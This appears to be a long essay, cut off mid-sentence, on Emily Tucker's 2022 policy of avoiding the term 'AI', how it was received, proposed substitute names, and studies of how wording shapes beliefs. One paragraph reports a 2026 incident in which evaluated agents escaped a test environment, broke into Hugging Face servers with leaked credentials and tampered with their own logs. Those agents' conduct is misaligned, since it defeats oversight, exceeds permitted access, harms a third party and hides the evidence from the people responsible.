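# Emily Tucker's decision to stop saying "AI": how it was received, and other calls to rename the technology

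## What Tucker announced and who took it up

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) is the name of a research field and, more loosely, of many computer systems, such as chatbots, translation software, chess programs, and programs that match photographs of the same face. The linguist Emily M. Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the phrase in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. "Machine learning" is the statistical branch of the field. Its practitioners design algorithms that extract patterns from existing data and apply those patterns to new data.

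*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes a 1976 complaint about this vocabulary by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show, and may well mislead himself. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anybody could still believe that it implemented some part of understanding.

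In March 2022 a similar complaint led one organization to change the terms it used. The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, in Washington, studies and campaigns against the harms that digital technologies do to individuals and communities. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, its executive director, Emily Tucker (2022), announced that the Center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence," "AI" and "machine learning" in this work. She offered no new general name. Instead, staff would describe each technology separately and say who was behind it.

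### The argument of the essay

Tucker begins with Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the source of the Turing test. In Turing's "imitation game" an interrogator questions a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion," but expected that by the end of the century usage would have changed enough for people to speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted."

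In 2022, Tucker thought that the prediction about the game had not come true but the one about language had. In her view, journalists and scholars routinely wrote of machines judging, interpreting, deciding and learning, and used "AI" where readers needed a careful description of a technology.

Tucker slightly oversimplifies Turing's view. She says he did not regard the imitation game as a version of the question of whether machines can think, or as a helpful guide to it, but Bender points out that he called the new problem "closely related" to the old one. This barely affects Tucker's argument, which depends only on Turing's prediction about usage, and he plainly made that prediction.

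Tucker argues that people began to talk about AI because technology companies compelled them to, through marketing and control of the market, and not because of real advances in computing. In her account, the companies were selling enormous processing power applied to enormous datasets, which they could amass because governments left them alone. For the history, she relies on the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, who dates the change to the 2012 debut of AlexNet, an image-recognition algorithm. Whittaker says large companies then rebranded machine learning and other data-intensive methods as AI and pitched it as suitable for nearly any purpose. Tucker adds that governments were willing customers because the products gave them cheap surveillance powers, which they could buy through procurement, without democratic oversight.

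This is the most dated part of the essay. Tucker wrote eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and she assumed that no computer was close to passing for a person. A reader today can reply that people speak differently partly because the machines have changed. That reply weakens her history much more than her complaint about the word, because "AI" leaves out a system's owner, method and customers even when the system is very capable.

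Tucker's central complaint is that "artificial intelligence," whatever scientists once meant by the phrase, now functions in everyday speech "primarily to obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize." She argues that institutions that want to consolidate power benefit when people do not try to understand the tools those institutions use on them. She cites research by the FrameWorks Institute as evidence of the phrase's effect, and concludes from it that people do not know what AI is and assume it is smarter than they are.

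In the last step of her argument, Tucker says that asking whether a machine can think requires asking what it means for a human being to think, and that privacy exists partly to protect the freedom to ask this. She fears that people will defer to computers as authorities and give up trying to know what their own minds can do, to the advantage of companies and governments. She does not fear the superintelligence of science fiction.

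Tucker contrasts Turing with the novelist James Baldwin. Baldwin had resented the English language because it reflected none of his experience, but then began to suspect that he had only imitated it and never tried to use it. Tucker calls the challenge he set himself "the Baldwin Test." By that standard, a writer who uses "AI" is imitating, because the writer has taken the phrase from the people who sell the product.

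The policy's modest form also comes from Baldwin. Tucker calls it a "creative practice" that she hopes will support intellectual discipline, and says she does not want to set up "new taboos." The policy applies only to the Center. She says the staff do not know what will happen to their thinking and writing without these "crutches," and that finding out is part of the purpose.

### Four guidelines

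Tucker published four guidelines for the Center and for anyone who wanted to join in:

1. Be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works. A writer who would have said that face recognition "uses artificial intelligence" might say that tech companies train algorithms on massive datasets to match images of faces. Where a full explanation would disrupt the argument or exceed the staff's expertise, they send readers to outside sources.
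2. Say what the writer does not know, where corporate or government secrecy is the reason. Tucker's example is employers who use "AI" to analyze workers' emotions. The Center might say that they use software "advertised as" able to label emotions from photographs and video, and that it cannot tell how the labeling works because the sellers call this a trade secret.
3. Name the corporations that create and spread the product.
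4. Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, and never to the technology. Tucker suggests "machine training" for "machine learning," because training sounds like something a person does with a machine.

Her example for the third guideline best shows how the policy changes a sentence. The original is "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits." Tucker rewrites it to say that the states contract with a company, ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, a face-matching algorithm, to verify identities. Her version doubles the sentence's length from 13 words to 26.

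The revised sentence is 13 words longer and identifies a contract, two companies and a technique, none of which a reader could learn from "AI." Each gives a claimant, a reporter or a legislator somewhere to start. They can request the contract's terms, and staff at ID.me and Amazon can answer questions. They can also ask about face matching, which can go wrong in different ways from, say, a program that checks addresses against a database. The original sentence already met the fourth guideline, since its subject was "states" and it gave the software no agency, but it made the states look like the only parties involved.

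The rewritten sentence does not satisfy every guideline either. It names the companies but hardly explains how the algorithm works. The face recognition example explains something about how the algorithms work but attributes them only to "tech companies". In the example about emotions, Tucker carefully admits ignorance but names neither an employer nor a vendor. These are minor failings, because she presents each sentence as an illustration of one guideline. But a writer who followed all four at once would probably produce long sentences, and would soon have to choose which facts the reader most needs.

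Even in the announcement, Tucker lapses slightly: she mostly puts "AI" in quotation marks, but she omits them when she writes that the public assumes AI is smarter than they are and when she refers to "the AI demon of speculative fiction." Anyone who discusses a popular belief about AI has to use the word that the believers use.

### Direct responses

The few known direct responses are a republication, a newsletter item, two academic papers and an entry in the Digital Government Hub, an online library that lists Tucker's essay for government staff. There is no known newspaper coverage. None of the people who responded said they would adopt the guidelines.

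The journalism website Tech Policy Press republished the essay on March 17, 2022, after it had appeared on the Center's Medium page. Republication brought the essay to people who work on technology policy, but does not show that the editors agreed with it or changed their own usage.

The only criticism came from the Gilbane Advisor, a content technology trade newsletter curated by Frank Gilbane, which made the essay its featured article in March 2022. In a brief comment, the newsletter agreed that words matter and that misuse of the terms is a problem, and it called the guidelines reasonable. But it argued that not all institutional misuse comes from the top or from greed, and that "language laziness" is the bigger problem.

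This is a fair objection to Tucker's history, and she gives no evidence that would settle how much of the habit comes from marketing and how much from convenience. But her remedy works about equally well either way, because writers have to find out what the product is before they can follow the first guideline, whether they were being lazy or were influenced by marketing.

The Gilbane Advisor also doubts that replacing "machine learning" with "machine training" helps, but doesn't say why. One possible reason is that dogs and apprentices learn when people train them, so the new phrase implies a human trainer but still suggests that the machine learns.

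Two groups of scholars cite the essay, for very different purposes. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, ran a survey experiment on whether human-like descriptions of a product make people trust it more. In their introduction, they mention the Center's decision and attribute it to the risk that the public will overestimate what these technologies can do. This narrow summary leaves out the essay's references to marketing, state surveillance and Baldwin. They also cite the essay as one of six sources for a category of human-like wording that portrays a machine as knowing, believing or deciding.

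Inie and colleagues neither endorse nor dispute the policy, but their practice overlaps with it. They explain in a note that discussion becomes clearer when people talk about the automation of specific tasks, which is close to Tucker's first guideline. However, they then adopt their own general term, "probabilistic automation," for all the fictitious systems in the experiment, whereas Tucker chose not to use a replacement of that kind.

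The clearest endorsement comes from *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) by Wood, Robbins and colleagues, seven researchers who work mainly in Germany on technology and ethics. They credit Tucker with a "useful and succinct discussion" of the hype around the term and with concrete policies against it, and they borrow her phrase about intellectual discipline in their conclusion.

Wood and colleagues avoid "AI" for a different reason from Tucker's. They survey what armies call AI and find systems with almost nothing in common. The US Department of Defense has a tool, GAMECHANGER, that helps staff search its policy documents, and Wood and colleagues think it meets a real need and raises few concerns. The German armed forces use a document-search system, iFinder, whose seller says its chatbot cannot fabricate answers. The researchers think this is almost certainly false, because a language model generates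 likely next words and has no tie to the truth. Other systems recommend targets, which raises worries about civilian deaths and about officers who accept a machine's suggestions too readily. A debate about "military AI" lumps all of these together, and Wood and colleagues warn that rules written on that basis could be unworkable or "downright foolish."

This is a better argument for Tucker's first guideline than Tucker gives, because it does not depend on anyone's motives, so even a reader who thinks well of technology companies can accept it. But Wood and colleagues adopt only part of the policy. They want people to avoid "AI" as far as possible, but they still use it in compounds such as "AI-enabled decision support systems." They also consider "machine learning," one of the three terms the Center discarded, precise enough.

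### Similar arguments

Other writers, not followers of Tucker, have said similar things since 2021. In *Unhype Artificial 'Intelligence'!*, the artist and media researcher Francis Hunger (2023) proposes replacing "artificial intelligence" with "automated pattern recognition" and recommends sentences in which humans set the machine in motion. He dates his list of substitutes to a tweet of July 9, 2021, eight months before the Center's announcement, and does not cite Tucker. His experience bears on her fourth guideline. He first replaced "learning" with "conditioning," by analogy with Pavlov's dogs, but decided after some discussion that this was not precise enough. He then tried "auto-refiguration," wondered whether he had arrived in "language hell," and concluded that there might be no direct replacement.

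Lucy Suchman, who studies the relations between people and machines, offers a reason for the policy that Tucker herself does not give. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how AI came to be treated as a single thing, even by people who argue fiercely about it. She argues that critics who attack "AI" without questioning that assumption help to sustain it, and that the appearance of a stable object attracts further investment. She wants closer attention to particular techniques, where people use them and with what effects. If Suchman is right, an advocacy group has a special reason to watch its vocabulary, because even its most hostile reports could strengthen the idea that there is one powerful thing to fear.

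Bender is the best-known critic of the term and a co-author of the 2024 experiment, so she had the chance to know Tucker's essay. Her 2026 encyclopedia article does not list it in its references. Bender and Inie do not mention it in their piece for Tech Policy Press, although their advice to describe what people use a system to do resembles the Center's. The site lists Tucker's essay below the piece as related reading.

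In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, object to talk of machines that learn, think and decide, and complain that people call everything "AI." But they still call the technology they are writing about "generative AI."

Georgetown University, the Center's parent institution, uses the term "AI." Its message to staff and students, *Generative AI at Georgetown*, refers to "the possibilities offered by Artificial Intelligence" and promises everyone access to Gemini, "Google's AI Assistant." The message follows Tucker's guidelines in part, by naming the product and the company. But it does not explain what Gemini is or how it works, and it calls Gemini an "assistant," which is a job title for a person.

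## Arguments for other names and for keeping "AI"

Tucker asks writers to do without any general name for these technologies. Most other critics of the term "AI" want a better general name, and a few would keep "AI" but mark it as doubtful. Following Tucker takes much more work than adopting a substitute, because the writer has to research each product instead of using search and replace.

### SALAMI and other mocking names

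In November 2019 Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed calling AI "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences," or SALAMI. He then asked whether SALAMI would develop consciousness or have emotions, and whether a person could fall in love with one. Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) repeats these questions and explains that the joke works because people had asked all of them about AI, and they sound much sillier about SALAMI.

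By spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, better-known writers were using the acronym. The novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow took it up in March, as Enge noted in *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?* In April, in Marketplace's interview *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), Bender called it "a much better term" than "AI." She said it lets people hear how ridiculous it is to ask whether the system is sentient or has good morals, and helps them see the system as a computer program.

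The SALAMI joke is a weaker argument than Drew McDermott's proposal to call a program's main loop "G0034," which is neutral and still lets a researcher show that the program does understand something. The joke may well break a habit of speech, but it cannot help anyone sort good claims from bad, because it makes every claim sound absurd, including the true ones. "SALAMI can predict the shape of a protein" is as funny as "SALAMI has feelings," but software does predict the shapes of proteins.

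In their book *The AI Con* (2025), which Creative Good quotes, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna suggest that readers either imagine scare quotes around every "AI" or replace it with a ridiculous phrase, such as "mathy maths," "a racist pile of linear algebra" or SALAMI. Scare quotes take almost no effort to add and leave the sentence easy to follow, but they show only that the writer has doubts. A reader of "States use 'AI' to verify identities" still doesn't learn about ID.me or Amazon.

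### Bender's case against the term

In her encyclopedia article, Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The original Dartmouth proposal already covered programming languages, computational complexity, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. She thinks general definitions fail because they depend on human intelligence, which is itself poorly defined. It is unclear, for example, whether a system counts as AI if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything that people can do. She also argues that the shared name makes chess programs, translation software and face matching look like one flexible learner, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes.

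That last claim was easier to defend a few years ago. A single chatbot can now translate, write software and describe photographs, so those tasks no longer require separate systems. But Bender is still right about much of what people call AI. A face-matching product and a chatbot come from different developers and fail in different ways, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

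In *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), Bender asks scientists to stop describing statistical modeling as "AI." Her example is a University of Washington news article about a professor who was "using AI" to improve hearing aids, apparently by modeling sounds and users' preferred settings. Within weeks, *Wired* reported that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group in the US government, planned to rewrite the Social Security Administration's software in months, probably with generative AI. An earlier plan had allowed five years. Bender fears that someone who reads both stories will conclude that "AIs" keep improving, and will find Musk's plan more plausible because the hearing aids work.

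She gives no evidence that readers reason this way, though it is a reasonable guess. They could also reason in the other direction, so that someone who has seen a chatbot invent court cases might distrust a good hearing aid. Being precise would therefore serve the professor's own interests as well as the public's.

Bender's most practical advice came in June 2026, in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026). She and Inie ask people to notice wording that makes the technology sound human, find an alternative and make a habit of it. They suggest "image labeling" for "image recognition," "conversation simulator" for "chatbot" and "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence." For "AI agent," meaning a language model connected to other software so that it can book flights or make purchases, they suggest "probabilistic, unverified software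 manipulator." They like the term's unpleasant acronym but would welcome something better.

Their position is close to Tucker's in that they say it is always better to name the specific system, and they treat "probabilistic automation" as a fallback. They are less strict than she is, because they still use "AI" for the industry and for an ideology, since people actually call both by that name.

Other critics have proposed their own changes. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier writes in *Oy AI* (2023) that "there is no AI," only a new kind of social collaboration that the term mystifies. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, argued in the *Guardian* in 2023 that the technology is neither artificial nor intelligent and that people should stop using the phrase "artificial intelligence." The philosopher David Gunkel proposes reviving "cybernetics," Norbert Wiener's 1948 name for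 the science of communication and control in animals and machines.

### The phrase is entrenched

In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) agrees with the criticism and says that the best solution would be to change the terminology completely. But he says a clean slate "seems unrealistic" because so many of the words are fixed scientific terms. He thinks they do no harm among specialists, who know the narrow technical meanings, but cause problems when they reach journalists, officials and the public. He therefore asks scientists and journalists to say "automated" instead of "intelligent," "calculation" instead of "decision," and "changing configuration" instead of "learning" outside specialist settings. He would discard only a few terms entirely, including "autonomy."

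History gives some support to his pessimism. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, preferred the name "complex information processing." Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks there would be many fewer myths to contend with if their name had won. It lost even though it had distinguished sponsors and the habit of saying "AI" had not yet formed. Replacing "AI" is much harder seventy years later, when laboratories, journals and companies have it in their names.

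But usage has changed several times since 1956. During the "AI winters," when funders lost interest in the field, researchers kept working on its practical problems, often without using the label, as Bender notes. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that five or ten years earlier people who built these systems tended to avoid "AI" and say "machine learning" or "deep learning." So practitioners can abandon the term when it becomes embarrassing, though they have not done so while it attracts money.

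Entrenchment is also a much stronger objection to renaming the technology than to dropping the term "AI". A new general name is of little use until other people know it. Tucker's policy doesn't depend on other people adopting it, because any reader can understand a sentence about a company that matches photographs of faces. However, people who search for work on "AI" may miss a Center report that never uses the word.

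Product names are even easier to change, because one company controls each of them. Rehak discusses a 2018 crash in California in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" hit a parked police car while its driver was not watching the road. He argues that very few people would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving." That is plausible, but one crash is not enough to tell whether the name misled the driver or the car had driven well enough until then to make him careless.

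### People already understand "AI"

Willison argues for keeping "AI" because people need an agreed name for this class of technology in order to discuss it, and "AI" is good enough. He had spent a year writing about "large language models," the systems behind chatbots, and had to explain the phrase at the start of every article. He proposed to say "AI" and correct the science-fiction associations separately, by telling people that ChatGPT is not "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

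Two days later he apologized. He wrote in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that there were many good arguments against the term and that he had been rude to the people who made them. He still preferred to spend his time explaining what the systems do, but he now called this a personal decision and said he had been wrong to imply that others should make the same one.

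Dan Hon, a technology consultant, read the first post before the apology. In *How old things keep living; Impossible AI; Look, just call it AI* (2024), an issue of his newsletter, he agrees that people who insist on more precise terms are losing, and that a random person asked what AI is would probably mention ChatGPT. But he thinks many people do take AI to be artificial general intelligence, because it talks like the computers in films, and he sees this as a difficulty for Willison.

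So there is some doubt about what people understand by "AI." *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that many of the field's words have a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one, and that researchers and companies benefit from having both. A company can let customers hear the everyday sense and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and do not think it requires an intention to deceive. The software developer Glyph Lefkowitz, whom Willison quotes at length, is harsher. He says many marketers and executives use the label precisely because laypeople misunderstand it, although he adds that much of the deception is unintentional, since a firm in an industry that everyone calls AI gains nothing by quibbling over the word.

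Still, a term can be worth keeping even if its boundaries are unclear. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, compares "AI" to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, one whose members share overlapping similarities but no single essential feature. Sinha also cites privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove analyzed in the same way. The comparison weakens the case for discarding "AI" merely because it covers unlike things. Tucker's own organization, the Center on Privacy and Technology, has two loosely defined terms in its name. Sinha does not defend the term "AI" and thinks its humanlike associations distort regulation, but that objection is separate from the charge that the term is incoherent.

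Whether "AI" is a useful term depends on the subject. A writer describing how a state checks the identity of benefit claimants doesn't need a general term, and loses information by using one. But writers do need one to discuss an industry, a research field or public opinion, and Tucker's guidelines offer little help there. Some of the alternatives are also grander than "AI." The US government's order to say "Super Intelligence" instead drops the word "artificial." After the order, Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, complained that the shared vocabulary already put far too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice.

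### Substitutes have faults of their own

Quintarelli's acronym drew this objection within about a day. On an Italian mailing list where he had announced it, a subscriber who signs as Giacomo (2019) welcomed the idea but replied that "Learning" was still too anthropomorphic. He added that these things were not algorithms but actual software, with bugs. He suggested keeping the acronym and changing the words to "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences." This wording is more careful but hard to remember, though perhaps that doesn't matter, since the joke never depended on what the letters stood for.

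Gunkel instead objects that the new names cover too little. He says that SALAMI and "applied statistics," a term suggested by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, describe recent machine learning but not older systems, which follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. "Probabilistic automation" has the same limit, and Bender and Inie admit that it fits many but not all of the products that companies sell as AI.

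Gunkel's own candidate, "cybernetics," has both problems. It covers too much, since the standard example in its literature is a thermostat. It also comes from the Greek word for a person who steers a boat. Gunkel recommends it because it concentrates on "decision-making capabilities," but "deciding" is one of the verbs Tucker objects to when writers apply it to machines. A duller name would not have kept human vocabulary out of the field, since even Newell and Simon explained "complex information processing" by listing learning and problem solving as examples.

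Some substitutes lose information along with the metaphor. Bender and Inie want to replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output," because software does not perceive anything and so cannot misperceive. But people use "hallucination" for a specific fault, a confident statement that is false or invented. An undesirable output could also be an insult, a computer virus or a page copied from a novel. "Invented citation" or "false statement" would avoid the metaphor and still identify the fault.

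One reply is that a substitute only has to mislead less than the word it replaces. "Image labeling," for example, is short, clear and accurate for software that attaches labels to pictures. Tucker can also reply that these faults mostly belong to general names, which she does not propose. But "machine training," a substitute she does suggest, has the same problems as the other proposed names. These attempts suggest that describing the technology works better than renaming it, because a name that covers a broader class of systems is more likely to be wrong about some of them.

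### The machines have improved

Tucker's assumption that no computer was close to passing for a person was out of date within about three years. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers played 1,023 rounds of the imitation game, each lasting up to five minutes. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, interrogators picked it over the real person as the human 73 percent of the time.

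Without that persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36 percent of the time. Even this result fulfills Turing's prediction, though about 25 years late. He predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 percent of the time, and they were right 64 percent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 percent figure was a forecast for about the year 2000, not the pass mark. Turing's actual question was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as they are when a man and a woman play the game.

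The result also holds in Finnish, a less favorable setting. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected judges to beat chance because models see much less Finnish than English in training. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own instructions, and the test had no time limit. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for the judges. Judges did worst when they relied on style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

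Someone who wants to defend the word "intelligence" would do better to point to systems that write working software or prove theorems than to the Turing test, because success at those tasks does not depend on fooling a judge. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anybody noticing. They also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators picked it as the human 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than the much more capable GPT-4o.

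Bender and Inie would not accept that evidence either, because they hold that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This position is coherent, and many people share the intuition behind it. But if no performance could justify the word, critics should stop citing the failures of today's chatbots as evidence against it. People who use "intelligence" to mean an ability to solve hard problems are not making an obvious mistake when they apply it to a system that solves them.

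Earlier critics' arguments often depended on machines staying weak. Rehak, for example, contrasted the brain's 100 billion neurons with artificial networks of "hundreds or thousands," and saw no sign that the gap would soon close. Even in 2021, the largest networks were far bigger than that. Better machines weaken Tucker's history of the term and also cast doubt on her remark that computers "have no capacity to show up to human beings as friends." The remark needs at least a qualification, since Bender and Inie themselves worry about people who feel friendship or romantic attachment toward chatbots, although they insist that the feeling goes only one way.

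The rest of her argument does not depend on what the machines can do. Even if ID.me's face matching were perfect, a person whose claim the state rejected would still need to know that ID.me was involved. However good an employer's emotion-detecting software was, the seller's secrecy would still prevent workers from checking it. Better machines arguably make these points more urgent, because governments and employers will hand more decisions to software that works well.

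Tucker's rule that writers should attribute agency only to people is harder to defend as machines improve. Sinha describes a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a restricted test environment, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with their own logs. He objects to news reports of "rogue agency," yet his own account describes the agents as bypassing, harvesting and tampering. It is hard to see how else he could have put it. "OpenAI employees broke into Hugging Face" would follow Tucker's rule but be false, because no employee chose those steps. "OpenAI ran a test in which its software broke into Hugging Face" departs from the rule, but it is accurate and still names the company accountable for the break-in.

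## Experiments and interviews on whether the wording matters

Tucker and Bender both assume that the words people read about a technology change what they believe about it. This assumption covers at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that the noun "AI" makes people think differently about a system than a duller noun would. The second is that human-like verbs such as "learns" and "decides" also affect how people think about the system, whatever noun is used. The third is that naming the company behind a system changes whom people hold responsible for it.

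Researchers have tested two of these claims fairly directly. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, varied the noun used for the technology. Inie and colleagues varied the human-like wording, as did Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* None of these studies isolates the effect of naming a company, though one comparison by Hou and colleagues comes close.

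### What people mean by "AI"

Tucker's own evidence came from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues. For *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021), its researchers Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the American public for two hours each, mainly about the use of predictive algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care.

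The interviewees used "AI" for almost any impressive new technology. They thought of Fitbits and glucose monitors, whether or not those devices relied on AI, much more readily than Google's search engine. Some thought intelligence meant storing information, and reasoned that AI must be superior because a computer can draw on the whole internet. So Tucker had grounds for saying that people misunderstand and overrate AI.

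Interviews like these can show which ideas people hold and how they reason from them, but 25 people are too few to show how common the ideas are. The interviews also cannot show that the phrase "artificial intelligence" caused the ideas, because there was no second group who discussed the same systems under another name. Conklin and colleagues trace the confusion partly to science fiction and partly to deeper beliefs about intelligence, humanity and technology, which might well persist under a new name.

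Few interviewees worried about "Big Brother." They generally liked the idea of using AI to watch for crime and child abuse, and one suggested implanting chips in children at risk. Tucker could fairly reply that a careful description of what such software does would have given them more reasons to object, but the interviewers did not test this.

Conklin and colleagues advise writers to keep the term "AI" and explain what they mean by it. The follow-up, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), draws on survey experiments, focus groups and further interviews. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. In early tests, people who read this definition were more likely to reject the idea that AI is developing consciousness. Adding that AI is not aware or conscious calmed people who had feared it would take over, but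 the researchers warn that the addition might also make AI seem objective and free of error.

The researchers count this calming effect as a success because they regard fear of a takeover as a misconception that distracts from present harms. Many AI researchers would dispute that. Still, the result suggests that a sentence of explanation can correct some of the beliefs Tucker worries about, even if people keep saying "AI".

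### Changing the noun

Langer and colleagues ran two online experiments, mostly with British participants. In one, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence," "algorithm," "computer program," "automated system" and "machine learning." They rated the system on six properties without knowing anything else about it.

Participants thought a system called "artificial intelligence" was more human-like than one described by most of the other terms. They also thought it was harder to control than a "computer program" and more capable than an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "machine learning". The choice of term accounted for 14 percent of the variation in how human-like the system seemed and 18 percent of the variation in how capable it seemed.

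But the term made no significant difference when the same people rated whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen specific tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led participants to treat every term as "not a human."

In the other experiment, 622 people read a short story about a decision at work. The decision-maker either assigned a factory worker to check a machine part or evaluated a customer service worker from recordings of his calls. The researchers called the decision-maker "a manager" or one of six technical terms, and asked participants how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it.

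In this study, participants rated decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer overall than decisions by "artificial intelligence", and trusted both of those and a "robot" more. The term mattered most when the task was evaluating calls, where average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored highest for that task but lowest for assigning maintenance work. The task made more difference than the name, and the name had no effect on a separate seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

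These results only partly support Tucker's complaint that the phrase glamorizes the technology. People thought "artificial intelligence" sounded powerful, but they were less willing to let it judge an employee. An employer who wants staff to accept software that scores their phone calls might do better to call it a statistical model. An advocacy group that replaced "AI" with a technical-sounding noun could make such software more acceptable, which is the opposite of what the Center wants.

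Tucker's policy partly avoids this problem, because she would describe the scoring of calls and name the seller. Langer and colleagues expect details about how a system works to weaken the effect of the term, though they did not test this. They also published about seven months before ChatGPT's release, and "artificial intelligence" probably brings different things to mind now.

### Human-like descriptions and trust

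Inie and colleagues invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal research programs, and described each product once in human-like terms and once in plainer ones. A restaurant app, for example, either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations." The 954 participants saw every pair, always with one product described in each style, and chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they thought would give users better output, or both.

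The human-like descriptions had no significant advantage overall. When asked about their own trust, participants chose them 2,544 times and the plainer ones 2,441 times, a split of 51 to 49. The split was almost identical when participants were asked which would produce better output.

There were exceptions. In the combined results on personal trust, people preferred the human-like versions of the apps that recommended restaurants and investments, and of the personal assistants that handled budgets and email. In the first of the two studies, they preferred the plainer descriptions of military drones. People preferred one of the two legal programs when it was described as having a "digital brain" and the other when it was not.

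The two studies suggest that the product mattered more than the kind of human-like verb used to describe it. In the first, participants favored descriptions with words for thinking, such as "understands" and "remembers," in 56.5 percent of the choices about personal trust. In the second, the researchers used those words to describe tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the advantage disappeared. Participants favored the recommendation apps and assistants, now described with verbs of action such as "collects" and "chooses," in 55 percent of the choices.

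Some of the exceptions may be due to chance. Five of the 32 tests on product pairs were significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce one or two. But four of those five concerned the recommendation apps and the assistants, so a small effect on those products is plausible.

The design also made an effect of wording hard to detect. Participants had to choose a product even if they distrusted both, and many said they had picked the less bad option. One trusted AI more with transporting goods than with transporting people. Such differences between products could easily outweigh the effect of changing a verb.

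The experiment also did not test what happens when a writer drops "AI." Most of the products had "AI" in both descriptions or in neither. The researchers replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" for only two products, an email assistant called Cameron in the first study and a clothes-shopping app in the second. Of the people who chose Cameron for themselves, 81 had read the "artificial intelligence" version and 61 the other. For the shopping app, the figures were 33 and 30. The verbs changed along with the noun, so the effect of the noun alone is hard to judge from either result.

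The participants' comments are more informative because they point to a danger in renaming AI. Readers who dislike AI may take an unfamiliar name for a different and safer technology. One participant who had read the reworded description of Cameron would trust it with personal data "more than any AI," apparently without realizing that it was AI. Another expected a legal program to be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks," although the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks." These comments do not show how often such mistakes happen.

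A 2025 experiment by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy compared the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" for AI in cars. According to a summary by Hou and colleagues, the choice of label did not affect judgments of the product overall. The experiment is only indirectly relevant to Tucker's policy, which concerns nouns and verbs more than words of praise.

### Human-like descriptions and opinions about AI

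Hou and colleagues ran the most thorough test of anthropomorphic language. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They answered questions about AI before and after reading.

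The researchers prepared two versions of each set of articles. They replaced verbs that suggest human abilities and rewrote sentences in which the system acts to describe people using it as a tool. For instance, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plainer one. They kept the facts the same as far as possible.

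The questions fell into five groups: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The researchers calculated thirteen outcomes from the answers.

They used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent. An ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. The calculation compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses:

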